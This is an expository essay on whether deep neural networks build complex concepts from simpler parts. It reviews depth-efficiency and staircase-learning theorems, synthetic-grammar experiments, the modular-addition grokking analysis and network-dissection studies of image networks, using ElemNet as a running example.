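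Depth has less of an advantage than this comparison suggests. The figure for shallow networks covers every function of eight inputs with this smoothness, including those without a tree structure, and a particular tree-shaped function may be much easier for a shallow network to approximate. For instance, a plain sum of eight inputs has the tree form, but depth doesn't help with it. Poggio and colleagues treat multiplication as the typical case where depth does help, and they list specific functions with a proven gap between shallow and deep networks. The deep network also has to contain the function's tree among its connections. A fully connected network like ElemNet contains many trees, but training then has to set all the connections, not only those in the right tree.

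Poggio and colleagues compare their functions to objects made of parts and sentences made of words, but the mathematics only requires each h to be smooth and take few inputs. An h doesn't have to compute anything we would recognise as a part.

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, has an example in which the intermediate results clearly aren't concepts. It uses a triangle-shaped function on the numbers from 0 to 1:

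T(x) = 2x if x ≤ ½, and 2(1 − x) if x > ½

The graph of T has two straight pieces, one going up and one going down. Applying T to its own output gives four pieces, and each further application doubles the number, so five applications give a sawtooth with 32. A network can compute T with three ReLU units,

T(x) = ReLU(2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½))

so it needs 15 units for the whole sawtooth. A network with one hidden layer needs at least 31, because each ReLU can add only one bend. With 20 applications, the deep network needs 60 units and the shallow one more than a million. The general reason is that adding two functions at most adds up their numbers of pieces, whereas composing them can multiply the numbers.

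If we start from x = 0.3, the five stages produce 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4. Each stage folds the line in half and stretches it. Depth greatly reduces the number of units needed here, yet it would be strange to call any of these numbers a simpler concept that helps determine what the final 0.4 means. So depth being efficient for some task is not evidence that the network composes concepts.

The sawtooth is also a rather fragile example because, as *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) points out, it depends on the exact height of the triangle. If we shrink T to a sixth of its height and apply it five times, the result is a single triangle 1/486 high. The full-height version works because it gets steeper with each application, reaching a slope of 32 after five. The paper proves that depth loses its advantage in this example if we measure a network's complexity by a norm (roughly, the size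 of its weights) instead of by the number of units. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the sawtooth result doesn't prove that practical tasks have this structure or that training would find the compact deep solution.

### Why training can climb a staircase

To see what training finds, it helps to compare two functions whose inputs are +1 or −1 with equal probability:

x₁x₂x₃

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

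The bare product looks simpler, but it's much harder to learn. If you know only that x₁ is +1, the product is still +1 half the time and −1 half the time. Knowing two of the inputs doesn't help either. Training works by small improvements, and here a network that has found one or two of the relevant inputs does no better than one that has found none. (The staircase lamp is the same kind of function with two inputs: if up is +1 and down is −1, the lamp is on when x₁x₂ = −1.)

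With the longer function, each term the network learns reduces the error. The best constant guess has an average squared error of 3. Learning x₁ reduces the error to 2, learning x₁x₂ to 1, and learning the full product to zero. In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) call such functions staircases and prove that a deep network can learn them efficiently.

In the proof, each unit squares a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant. Such a unit can multiply two inputs, because (x₁ + x₂)²/2 − 1 equals x₁x₂ when each input is +1 or −1. Training proceeds one unit at a time. A unit that receives only x₂ and a constant stays at zero, since x₂ alone is unrelated to the target. A unit that receives x₁ and a constant learns x₁, leaving an error of x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. A later unit that receives this learned x₁ and x₂ learns x₁x₂, and another multiplies that by x₃.

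The network does build one term from another here, since the unit for x₁x₂ computes its value from the unit for x₁. But the training procedure is unusual. It finishes each layer before starting the next, uses very sparse connections, and sets small weights to zero. Abbe and colleagues say they made these choices to keep the proof manageable, and they conjecture that ordinary networks learn staircases too.

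A test of this used a residual network, in which layers add their results to what they receive, with 30 inputs and five layers of 40 ReLU units. The network learned a ten-step staircase almost perfectly, picking up the terms from shortest to longest. It made no real progress on the bare product of the same ten inputs. There are about 30 million ways to choose ten inputs out of 30, and the bare product has no simpler terms that would help the network find the right ten.

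The order here is an order in time, which doesn't prove that networks build concepts layer by layer. The network learned ten steps with five layers, so it can't have used one layer per step. The effect doesn't even require a second hidden layer. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) proved in *The merged-staircase property* that networks with a single hidden layer and very many units can learn the three-step staircase from a number of examples proportional to the number of inputs, but can't learn the bare product from so few. The essential condition is that the terms can be put in an order where each adds at most one new input.

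In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) extend this to functions with larger jumps. They conjecture that for d inputs, training time grows roughly as

d^max(leap, 2)

where the leap is the largest number of new inputs that the network has to find at once. With 100 inputs, this is 10,000 for any staircase with single steps, a million for the bare product of three inputs, and 10²⁰ for the bare product of ten. They prove a version of the conjecture for some functions and networks with one hidden layer, which find the relevant inputs one after another. So when Liu and colleagues find that image networks learn low-order interactions first, this doesn't imply that the low-order interactions are in the early layers.

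The staircase result also implies that the parts depend on the task. A network could build x₁x₂x₃ by multiplying x₁x₂ by x₃, or by multiplying x₂x₃ by x₁. Training on the staircase above favours x₁x₂ because it is one of the target's terms. If the target were x₃ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃, training would favour x₂x₃ instead, although the final product is the same. For ElemNet, this suggests that training would build on features that help to predict formation energy by themselves. The presence of fluorine or oxygen is a likely candidate, since compounds with a lot of either tend to have very negative energies. It's less obvious that the number of electrons an element gives up would help by itself.

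### How later layers repair earlier ones

On the textbook picture, you might expect a network to finish its simple features before it builds on them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, argue that this would often fail, because early layers trained alone learn the wrong features. Their example is the target

x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)²

for a network whose units square their inputs. Ideally, a lower layer would compute x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, and a higher layer would add x₃² to it and square the result. But squaring the bracket also produces the term 0.1x₃⁴, which is simple enough for the lower layer to fit. Trained alone, the lower layer may therefore learn something like

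(x₁² + √0.1 x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴

which has x₃ mixed into it. If its weights were then frozen, the higher layer would have to build on a faulty part. When both layers train together, the higher layer gradually takes over the complicated last term. The lower layer then no longer reduces the error by including x₃, so its feature moves back toward x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that this happens for a class of targets generated by networks with the same design as the learner. The error in a lower layer's features shrinks as the contribution of the layers still to be learned gets smaller. They note that other networks might fit the target equally well with very different hidden features, and prove that their training procedure avoids those networks. So matching outputs together with a particular way of training can sometimes determine what a network contains, even though matching outputs alone did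 not do so for the two lamp networks.

Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem guarantees recovery of the features only up to a rotation, so a layer as a whole has the right content, but its individual units may not. The theorem also requires each deeper layer of the target to contribute much less than the one before. Allen-Zhu and Li defend this assumption with results on the CIFAR-10 photographs, where a network with two hidden layers classifies more than 75% of images correctly and going from depth seven to eight adds less than one percentage point. The target's depth must also grow more slowly than log log d, where d is the number of inputs. Even for a million inputs, log log d is below 3.

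Experiments with ordinary image networks suggest that the effect also occurs outside these conditions. Allen-Zhu and Li trained only the first layer of AlexNet for 80 passes through the data, until its features stopped improving. When they then trained all the layers together, the first layer's features improved further. They also trained other image networks one layer at a time, freezing each layer before adding the next. In moderately wide networks, accuracy on new images stopped improving after the third layer and was much lower than with joint training.

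This means that later layers help shape early features, such as edge detectors, during training. The network does not finish learning these features before it builds on them, though once trained it can still compose them into more complex ones.

### Theorems about hierarchies of concepts

Lynch and Mallmann-Trenn (2019), in *Learning Hierarchically-Structured Concepts*, start from a hierarchy of concepts. In their example, a human consists of a head and a body, a head of eyes and a mouth, and a body of arms and legs. They prove that a layered network of units that either fire or stay silent can learn to recognise every concept in such a hierarchy. The network also recognises a human when some parts are missing, such as the mouth or legs. It learns through a local, biologically inspired rule rather than gradient training. The rule strengthens the connections from relevant units and weakens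 the others.

This is composition of concepts almost by definition, but the result depends heavily on its assumptions. Each concept has its own unit, and the network has to learn "head" and "body" before it sees examples of "human". No two concepts may share a part, so a wheel can't belong to both a car and a bicycle. This restriction removes much of what makes composition useful, since a separate concept of "brown" is useful because it applies to both cows and pianos. Lynch and Mallmann-Trenn present the work as a first step and name overlapping concepts as an important next step.

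Until recently, most theorems about gradient training covered only two or three layers. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) proves that much deeper residual networks, trained layer by layer, efficiently learn a hierarchy of labels without information about which labels depend on which. The network has to learn many labels at once, the simplest of which are easy functions of the input, while the others are easy functions of simpler labels. For images, Daniely suggests "curved line" as an early label and "leaf" as a later one.

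The labels in Daniely's theorem can be good concepts, but only because the teacher supplies them. Each training example comes with *all* of its labels, from the simplest to the most complex. Daniely acknowledges that real examples usually come with only one, and hopes future work can deal with this. He also suggests that the internet has provided something similar for large language models, because people have described so many things there at every level of detail. That is plausible but still a hypothesis, and it doesn't apply to ElemNet, which was trained on a single number for each compound, without labels such as "salt" or "charge-balanced".

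*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a deep network can learn a hierarchy without intermediate labels. The data come from the random hierarchy model, an artificial grammar that expands a label into longer and longer strings of symbols. The network sees only the final string and the label. The paper proves that if the grammar has L levels and m ways to expand each symbol, a convolutional network with L layers needs roughly m^L examples. Earlier researchers conjectured that a shallow network needs about m^(s^L), where s is the number of symbols each symbol expands into, but this is still unproved. With m = 4, s = 2 and L = 3, the deep network would need 64 examples and the shallow one 65,536, ignoring constants.

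They also describe three conditions that together make it possible to learn a hierarchy one layer at a time:

- The final answer correlates with the lower-level parts, so the early layers can learn something before the later ones have learned anything.
- The early layers don't also fit aspects of the answer that belong to higher levels.
- Fitting the answer leads the early layers to features that later layers can reuse.

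The bare product of three inputs violates the correlation condition. Allen-Zhu and Li's example violates the condition about fitting higher levels, so its layers have to train together. Ren and colleagues consider the conditions sufficient but not necessary.

The proof uses a network built to group symbols the same way the grammar does, so the network doesn't have to discover how the parts fit together. Its layers learn proxies for the grammar's rules that are good enough for the next layer to build on, rather than the rules themselves, which in general can't be recovered exactly from strings and labels. So even where theory guarantees that a network builds its answer in stages, those stages may not contain the parts that a person would write down.

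*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) proposes a more general criterion, based on a simplified model of training in which each new layer learns simple features of the current representation that are statistically related to the task. Depth helps if each step makes the next useful feature detectable in this way. It isn't enough for the target to be a composition of functions. The criterion explains why a staircase is learnable and a bare product isn't. It also allows for features that predict well but have no particular meaning.

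### Does the world have the right structure?

These theorems all assume a target that has parts, so they apply to real networks only if real tasks have suitable parts. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) reviews two reasons to think they do. One is that physical processes often work through local interactions between neighbouring scales, which could give their results a hierarchical structure. The other is that any function a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down into steps with few inputs each. This second argument is so general that it gives little support to the composition claim. It also covers Telgarsky's sawtooth and the bare product of ten inputs, so a target can have such steps without the steps being meaningful or learnable by training.

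The argument from physics is more promising for a case like ElemNet, because a compound's energy arises from electrons, atoms and bonds. But ElemNet receives only the proportions of the elements, and the steps from those to energy needn't match the physical ones. To apply any of these theorems to ElemNet, someone would first have to work out how formation energy breaks down into simpler functions of the proportions, and which of those functions reduce the network's error before it has learned the rest. Researchers hoped the network would learn much of this from data. Even then, a theorem could show only that networks of this kind can learn the parts, or probably will. Whether the ElemNet that Jha and colleagues trained learned them depends on its final weights.

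## Experiments in which the right parts are known

Learned parts are much easier to find when researchers already know what to look for. In a synthetic task, researchers write the rules that generate the data, so they know the intermediate steps. They can then train an ordinary network on the data and check whether its layers contain those steps. Nobody knows the right parts for ElemNet, where charge balance is only one of several descriptions that fit the second layer. Training on synthetic tasks can clearly produce networks that compose, but whether it does depends a lot on the task and the training settings.

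### Learning which parts are interchangeable

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model, the artificial grammar that Ren and colleagues later used in their theorem. A class label expands step by step into a string. Each symbol has m possible expansions, which are synonyms because swapping one for another never changes the class. Two different symbols never share an expansion, and each symbol's expansions are chosen at random.

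Here is a small instance with two classes, two levels and m = 2:

- Class 1 becomes XY or YZ, and class 2 becomes ZX or XZ.
- X becomes ab or ca.
- Y becomes bb or ac.
- Z becomes cc or ba.

The string "abac" belongs to class 1 because ab comes from X, ac comes from Y, and XY is an expansion of class 1. Replacing ab with ca gives "caac", which is still in class 1. The grammar produces 16 strings.

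A network sees only the strings and their classes, but it can discover the synonyms from how often each pair of letters occurs in each class. These are the counts for the first two letters:

| First two letters | Strings in class 1 | Strings in class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 2 | 2 |
| ca | 2 | 2 |
| bb | 2 | 0 |
| ac | 2 | 0 |
| cc | 0 | 2 |
| ba | 0 | 2 |

Synonyms have identical counts, and pairs that come from different symbols have different ones. With only a sample of the strings, chance variation blurs this pattern. Let n be the number of classes, L the number of levels, v the number of symbols at each level and P the number of training examples. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate the relative size of the real differences as √(mv/m^L) and that of the chance variation as √(nmv/P). The two are equal when

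P = n × m^L

In the experiments, deep networks needed about as many examples as the formula gives. With eight classes, eight symbols per level, eight expansions per symbol and three levels, that is 4,096 examples out of nearly 17 million possible strings. Networks with one hidden layer needed a fixed share of all possible strings even to reduce their error to 70% of the error from random guessing.

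To see what the deep networks had learned, Cagnetta and colleagues swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much each layer's activations changed, relative to the difference between two unrelated inputs. A ratio of 1 means that the swap changes the activations as much as replacing the whole input, and 0 means that it doesn't change them. With enough training examples, swapping the lowest-level synonyms, such as ab for ca, had no effect on activations from the second layer onward. Swaps one level up also had no effect on the third layer, and so on.

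This is fairly good evidence of construction. In these networks each layer receives only the output of the one before, so if the second layer responds identically to ab and ca, no later layer can tell them apart. The later layers still get the class right, so they must be working from something like "X". But this is an inference from the order of the layers, and nobody changed the state for X to see whether the answer changed accordingly. The convolutional networks also had a design that matched the grammar, so they didn't have to discover which letters belong together. (Fully connected networks with enough layers gave similar results for the number of examples.)

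In a further experiment, Cagnetta and colleagues kept the hierarchy but chose rules that make every group of symbols equally common in every class, so that no single group indicates the class. Deep networks then did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings. With two classes, two symbols and two expansions, this task reduces to the bare products that, in theory, training also fails to learn. A network can therefore be unable to learn the hierarchy even when the data are perfectly hierarchical.

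### Grammars with ambiguous strings

The random hierarchy model is a simplified grammar. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, a 2025 paper that uses the same model, notes that probabilistic grammars in general don't allow an exact mathematical analysis. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) used harder grammars without such an analysis. In these grammars, the same letters can come from different symbols, and sometimes only the rest of a long string determines which.

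They trained transformers with 12 layers and 86 million weights, the size of the small version of OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, to predict the next letter. The five hardest grammars have seven levels and only three symbols at each level below the top, and their strings typically run to between 200 and 350 letters. The transformers never saw the symbols that generated the letters. After training, Allen-Zhu and Li used linear probes on the last layer to predict which symbol each letter came from at every level. These are the results for the hardest grammar:

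| Level of the symbol | Original GPT-2 design | GPT with relative positions | DeBERTa | Untrained GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the letters | 100 | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |
| Second | 97.6 | 97.5 | 99.6 | 49.9 |
| Third | 94.3 | 94.8 | 96.3 | 44.6 |
| Fourth | 88.4 | 92.9 | 84.0 | 59.1 |
| Just below the top | 85.9 | 93.5 | 77.5 | 68.6 |

*Probe accuracy in percent.*

A model with relative positions uses the distance between two letters instead of their absolute places in the string. DeBERTa, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden letters, did worst on the largest phrases. Allen-Zhu and Li explain that the nearest 20 or so letters are usually enough to fill a gap, so there is little need to learn the larger structure. Two transformers can learn different parts of the same grammar because their training tasks differ.

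Symbols near the top of the grammar became readable only in deeper layers, which closely resembles the textbook hierarchy. These symbols also took longer to learn, and the probes for lower levels kept improving while the network learned them. Allen-Zhu and Li connect this with the backward correction of features from their earlier theory.

The results pass the decodability test, with an untrained network as a control. The evidence for construction is only indirect. A standard parsing algorithm identifies short phrases in the string, then joins neighbouring phrases into larger ones. To do the same, a transformer has to combine information from the ends of neighbouring phrases, and the network's attention heads did favour these positions.

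However, one of the study's own comparisons weakens this argument. One transformer had fixed attention, which averages over the same number of preceding letters whatever they are, so it can't single out the ends of phrases. Probes on this network did about as well as those on the network with relative positions, scoring 93.2% and 93.5% at the two highest levels. Favouring the ends of phrases may help a transformer, but it evidently isn't necessary for making the symbols readable. The main analyses also didn't alter hidden states, so we don't know whether the transformers use what the probes find. The study didn't repeat any of the training runs.

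The learned grammar was also fragile. Transformers trained on clean strings completed a string correctly only about 30% of the time when about 15% of the letters at its start were corrupted. Adding errors to a tenth of the training data raised that rate to between 60% and 82%, depending on the kind of error.

*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) constructs transformers that parse strings generated by bounded-depth grammars from the bottom up. The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

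### Addition on a circle

The most complete evidence comes from a much smaller network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 = 37 because 150 − 113 = 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right too.

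It would be natural to look for digits and carrying inside the network. What the researchers found was trigonometry, in three steps:

1. The network turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which is a position on a circle. It does this for a handful of values of w, each a multiple of 2π/113.
2. It multiplies these values for the two numbers and combines the products:

 cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

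 sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb) = sin(w(a + b))

3. It scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is correct, and adds up the scores from the different circles.

The network needs several circles because a single circle scores some wrong answers almost as high as the correct one. It used the multiples 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 50, with the multiple 14 alone, the correct answer, 37, scores 1 and 45 scores 0.998. If all five circles count equally, 37 scores 5, 45 scores about 1.4, and 38 scores about −2.

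Multiplying cos(wa) by cos(wb) is the step from input features to interactions that the combination claim describes, because each value depends on one input and their product is an interaction between the two. The network's computation is also composition in the stricter sense, because it computes the position of the sum from the positions of the two numbers by a rule people can write down.

Nanda and colleagues checked this by examining the weights and by intervening on the network. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each circle, account for almost all of the step from the 512 hidden units to the answer. The predicted formula explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations along each direction. For example, the two products for the multiple 41 had weights of 44.8 and −44.8, as the cosine formula requires. Keeping only these ten directions halved the network's already tiny error,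 while removing them made the network perform worse than giving all 113 answers the same probability.

The network clearly passes the tests for decodability and use. Correspondence is easy to check because the formulas are theorems and the answers are correct for pairs outside the training set. The evidence for construction comes mainly from tracing the calculation through the weights. The interventions removed states or replaced them with their predicted values, but none moved one number around its circle while leaving everything else unchanged. Still, the network is small and every possible input can be checked, so I would be surprised if the account were wrong in substance.

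For roughly the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network mostly memorised the training pairs. It then built the circular method while its accuracy on new pairs stayed low. After about 9,400 passes, it discarded the memorised answers and began to generalise. Without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or something similar, it never made this change. A network can therefore fit its training data perfectly with or without composition, and a detail of the training procedure may determine which.

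### Parts that nobody expected

Duede says that if a network's parts are beyond human interpretation, they give us no reason to believe it composes concepts. The addition network shows that this applies to fewer cases than one might think. Nobody designed its parts or built circles into it, and someone testing only for familiar arithmetic would have found nothing. But the parts turned out to be quite simple once the researchers had the right description. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the algorithm as representing numbers as rotations and composing the rotations.

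Duede is still right about parts that *remain* uninterpretable, because the decisive interventions became possible only after someone recognised the sines and cosines. Mathematicians had long used these functions for problems that repeat in a cycle, which surely helped. Chemists may have no such existing description for whatever ElemNet uses.

The method recurs in later results, but not in every detail. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same trigonometric combination in an image generator that takes pictures of two numbers and produces a picture of their sum. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier findings that different training settings can lead to qualitatively different mechanisms, even on a task this small. Simple networks with one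 hidden layer used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers on the clock, which would be 56 here, while transformers used far fewer.

### Separable subroutines

*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) looked for parts in larger networks without first working out the whole algorithm by hand, as Nanda and colleagues had to. In one puzzle, three of four images show one shape inside another and touching it, and the network has to pick the image that doesn't. It could do this with one detector for "inside" and another for "touching", or by comparing each image with a stored template of the whole arrangement.

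To test whether the trained network has a separate part for "inside" or uses a template, the researchers froze it and searched for a small set of weights that could solve the "inside" part of the task with all the others set to zero. They then removed only this set from the full network. If "inside" is a separate part, the network should now fail when the answer depends on "inside" but still succeed when it depends on "touching". If the network uses a template, performance should drop equally in both cases.

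They ran this on two kinds of convolutional image network and on BERT-Small, a language model that had to find the sentence breaking a rule of grammar. A third kind of image network, a vision transformer, never learned the puzzles well enough to include. The results were mostly in the direction of separate parts, but they varied:

- For puzzles combining "inside" with the number of shapes, both parts of the image network ResNet50 were separable.
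- For puzzles combining "touching" with number, "touching" was separable in ResNet50, but number seemed to be spread more widely.
- For puzzles combining "inside" with "touching", removing either part from ResNet50 had no statistically clear selective effect.

As a control, the researchers ran the same search on untrained networks. It often found sets of weights that could solve one part of the puzzle in those networks too, so finding such a set proves little. Removing the set was more informative, because it reduced an untrained ResNet50 to guessing on everything. Three of the six results for the trained ResNet50 did not differ significantly from those for untrained networks. The comparison may also favor the trained networks, because Lepori and colleagues chose the search settings that gave the clearest separation in the trained networks and reused them for the untrained ones.

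This tests whether the network uses the parts, because it changes the network and checks a specific prediction. It is weaker evidence that the network builds each layer's contents from those of the layer before. A network can have separate detectors without doing that, and most of the ResNet50 searches that gave the clearest separation covered only the later half of the network. The method also finds only parts that researchers name in advance, so it would have missed the circles in the addition network unless someone had looked for them.

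### Swapping the roles of words

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested for a particular kind of structure. Their hypothesis is that a network stores each item together with its position by multiplying two lists of numbers, one for the item (the "filler") and one for the position (the "role"), and then adds the results. If fᵢ is the list for an item and rᵢ the list for its position, the whole sequence becomes

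E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, and W and b rearrange the total.

For example, let Q be (1, 2), M be (3, 1), first place be (1, 0) and second place be (0, 1). Then QM gives a table with Q's numbers in the first column and M's in the second, while MQ swaps the columns. This solves the problem of the duck and the capybara, where a plain sum doesn't record which animal is on top.

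One task was to reverse a list of letters. The networks had an encoder, which turns the letters into a single list of numbers, and a decoder, which produces the answer from those numbers. All ten copies of one network reversed new lists perfectly. McCoy and colleagues then fitted the formula to the encoder's output, replaced that output with the formula's values, and ran the original decoder on them. Across the networks they studied, this changed the behaviour little or not at all.

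They also applied the method to seven large language models, with a more demanding intervention. For the sentence "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they changed the role of "clever" from describing the subject to describing the object. The model then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. A formula fitted without any sentences that had "scientist" as their subject still worked for such sentences. That is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant by systematic thought, because the same word can take a new role without fitting the formula separately to that combination.

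The method shows that items and positions contribute separately to an internal state and that later processing uses them. It doesn't show a new concept arising from simpler ones, since "clever" remains the same item when its position changes. It therefore supports functional composition but provides little evidence about whether contents become more complex from layer to layer.

### From toy tasks to natural data

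These experiments show that ordinary training can produce composition. They are weaker evidence about how common composition is, because the researchers chose tasks with clear parts. In the random hierarchy model, for example, the same deep networks succeed or fail depending on whether low-level groups of symbols carry information about the class. We would need to know that the low-level parts of photographs or compounds carry similar information before extending the result to them.

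Cagnetta and colleagues roughly estimate how many training examples a network needs to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into their ten classes. If they assume three levels and between 5 and 15 equivalent versions of each part, their formula gives roughly 1,000 to 30,000, which is comparable to what modern networks need. The agreement is encouraging but not very informative, because the estimate varies by a factor of 27 and nobody has counted the levels or versions in real photographs.

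Size is another obstacle. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more mechanisms to solve harder tasks. Allen-Zhu and Li couldn't determine what each unit does in their 86-million-weight transformer, even though they had written the grammar. The Fourier method is also specific to modular addition, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out, so the same circles needn't appear elsewhere.

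For ElemNet, the most useful toy task would probably be artificial chemistry. Researchers could invent 86 elements, give each one a charge, and generate energies from a known rule that favors compounds whose charges balance. They could then train a network with ElemNet's design on only the proportions of elements in each compound and apply the LiCl test, shifting only the network's representation of one element's charge and checking whether its representation of balance changes to match. If the network failed to learn charges even there, it would be hard to believe that ElemNet learned them from real compounds, where the rule has many exceptions. If it succeeded, chemists would at least know how such a network represents charge, and could look for the same representation in the original.

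## What has been seen inside image networks

Unlike the synthetic tasks, photographs don't come with a grammar that specifies the right parts in advance. Researchers have to find candidate parts in an image network and then show that the network builds on them. They have largely done this for simple shapes such as curves. They have also found units that respond to whole objects and shown that the network uses these units, but they know less about how it assembles an object from its parts.

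### Pictures of what units respond to

The earliest evidence was visual. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014), Zeiler and Fergus covered small areas of a photograph with a grey box to find which areas determine a feature's value. Other researchers collected photographs, or generated images, that activate a unit most strongly. According to the review *Deep learning for computational biology*, these images tend to match the textbook hierarchy from edges to whole objects.

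Feature visualisation, which generates an image for a unit, usually starts from random noise. A program repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation. Everything in the final image is there because it helped to activate the unit, but the image is unlike anything the network normally receives. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos and colleagues built networks whose feature visualisations show arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the units respond to photographs. They also found that ordinary networks process feature visualisations very differently from real images. A generated picture of an eye therefore suggests that the unit may detect eyes, but this has to be tested with other images.

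### Counting detectors in each layer

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced visual impressions with a count. They used images in which people had marked 584 kinds of object, 234 kinds of part, 47 textures, 11 colours and some other concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they took the image positions where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared this region with the region of each concept:

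IoU = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if their intersection over union (IoU) was above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size pass if they share 8% of their area.

In AlexNet, an early image network with five convolutional layers, detectors for colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and more detectors for parts and objects appeared in the fifth. Among the units that people could interpret, raters accepted the automatically generated label for 37% in the first layer and 71% in the fifth.

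Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, gave more detailed numbers for VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers. It had learned to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and ski resorts. Here is how many different concepts matched at least one unit in two of its late layers:

| Layer | Objects | Parts | Materials | Colours |
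|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11th | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| 13th | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 |

The number of part concepts matched peaks in the 11th layer and the number of object concepts in the 13th, as the textbook hierarchy predicts. But the number of parts falls only from 25 to 22, and the 11th layer already matches more objects than parts. The counts also depend on the list of labels, which includes 584 objects but only 11 colours. A layer of excellent colour detectors can therefore match at most 11 concepts, while a layer of mediocre object detectors could match many more.

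As a control, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activations in AlexNet's fifth layer, replacing its 256 units with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixtures contain the same information, and the next layer could undo the rotation and give exactly the same answers. Yet the mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units did. Training had therefore aligned single units with nameable concepts far better than chance would. Three more training runs from different random starts produced similar numbers of detectors, though not necessarily for the same concepts.

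The detectors also depended on the task. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, and networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on single objects. This fits the theoretical result that training favours the parts that help with the answer. Detectors for single concepts aren't essential, since adding batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales activations during training, greatly reduced their number while accuracy stayed at about 50%.

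Deeper networks generally seem to match more concepts. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) ranks five network designs by how many different concepts their units match. ResNet, which is very deep, comes first, and AlexNet comes last. But VGG matches the most concepts relative to its number of units, so ResNet's lead may partly come from its wider final layer.

Detecting parts doesn't mean that a network treats an object as made of them. For people, an object cut at a natural joint still looks more like the whole than one cut at an arbitrary place. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* describes a test of this in VGG-16. Let dₙ be the distance between the activations for the whole object and for the naturally cut one, and dᵤ the same distance for the unnaturally cut one. The index

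(dᵤ − dₙ) / (dᵤ + dₙ)

is positive if the network resembles people in this respect. It was positive in the middle layers but turned negative around the fourth of the network's five blocks of convolutional layers. The layers with the most object detectors are thus among those that respond least like people to an object's natural parts.

### Removing and adding objects

One unit in the VGG-16 scene network responded to airplanes, although the network was trained without object labels. The unit's IoU was only 9%, but IoU can understate how good a detector is. In the 2020 study, the unit's region always covered 1% of all image positions, so if airplanes cover 0.1%, even a perfect detector scores only 10%. On a separate collection of photographs, a simple cut-off on the unit's activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

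To find out whether the network uses such units, Bau and colleagues set them to zero and measured how well it could still tell each scene from all the others. The four units that mattered most for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. These are the effects of removing units from the last convolutional layer, which has 512:

| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
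|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| The other 492 | 77.7 | 2.1 |

*Percent. Guessing would give 50 for ski resorts and 0.27 over all scenes.*

The same pattern held for the other scenes. On average, removing a scene's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0%. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), removing just one unit lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy for youth hostels fell by 23% and for bedrooms by 15%.

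This is good evidence that the network uses its object detectors, and some evidence that it constructs scenes from objects. It also bears on Duede's suggestion that networks represent their targets globally, because removing 20 units disabled recognition of one scene and left the rest almost intact. However, Bau and colleagues chose the units by how much damage their removal caused and looked at the labels afterwards, so they didn't predict that removing the snow detector would affect ski resorts. The removals also don't show how the network combines objects. It may need snow and mountains together, or each may add some evidence on its own.

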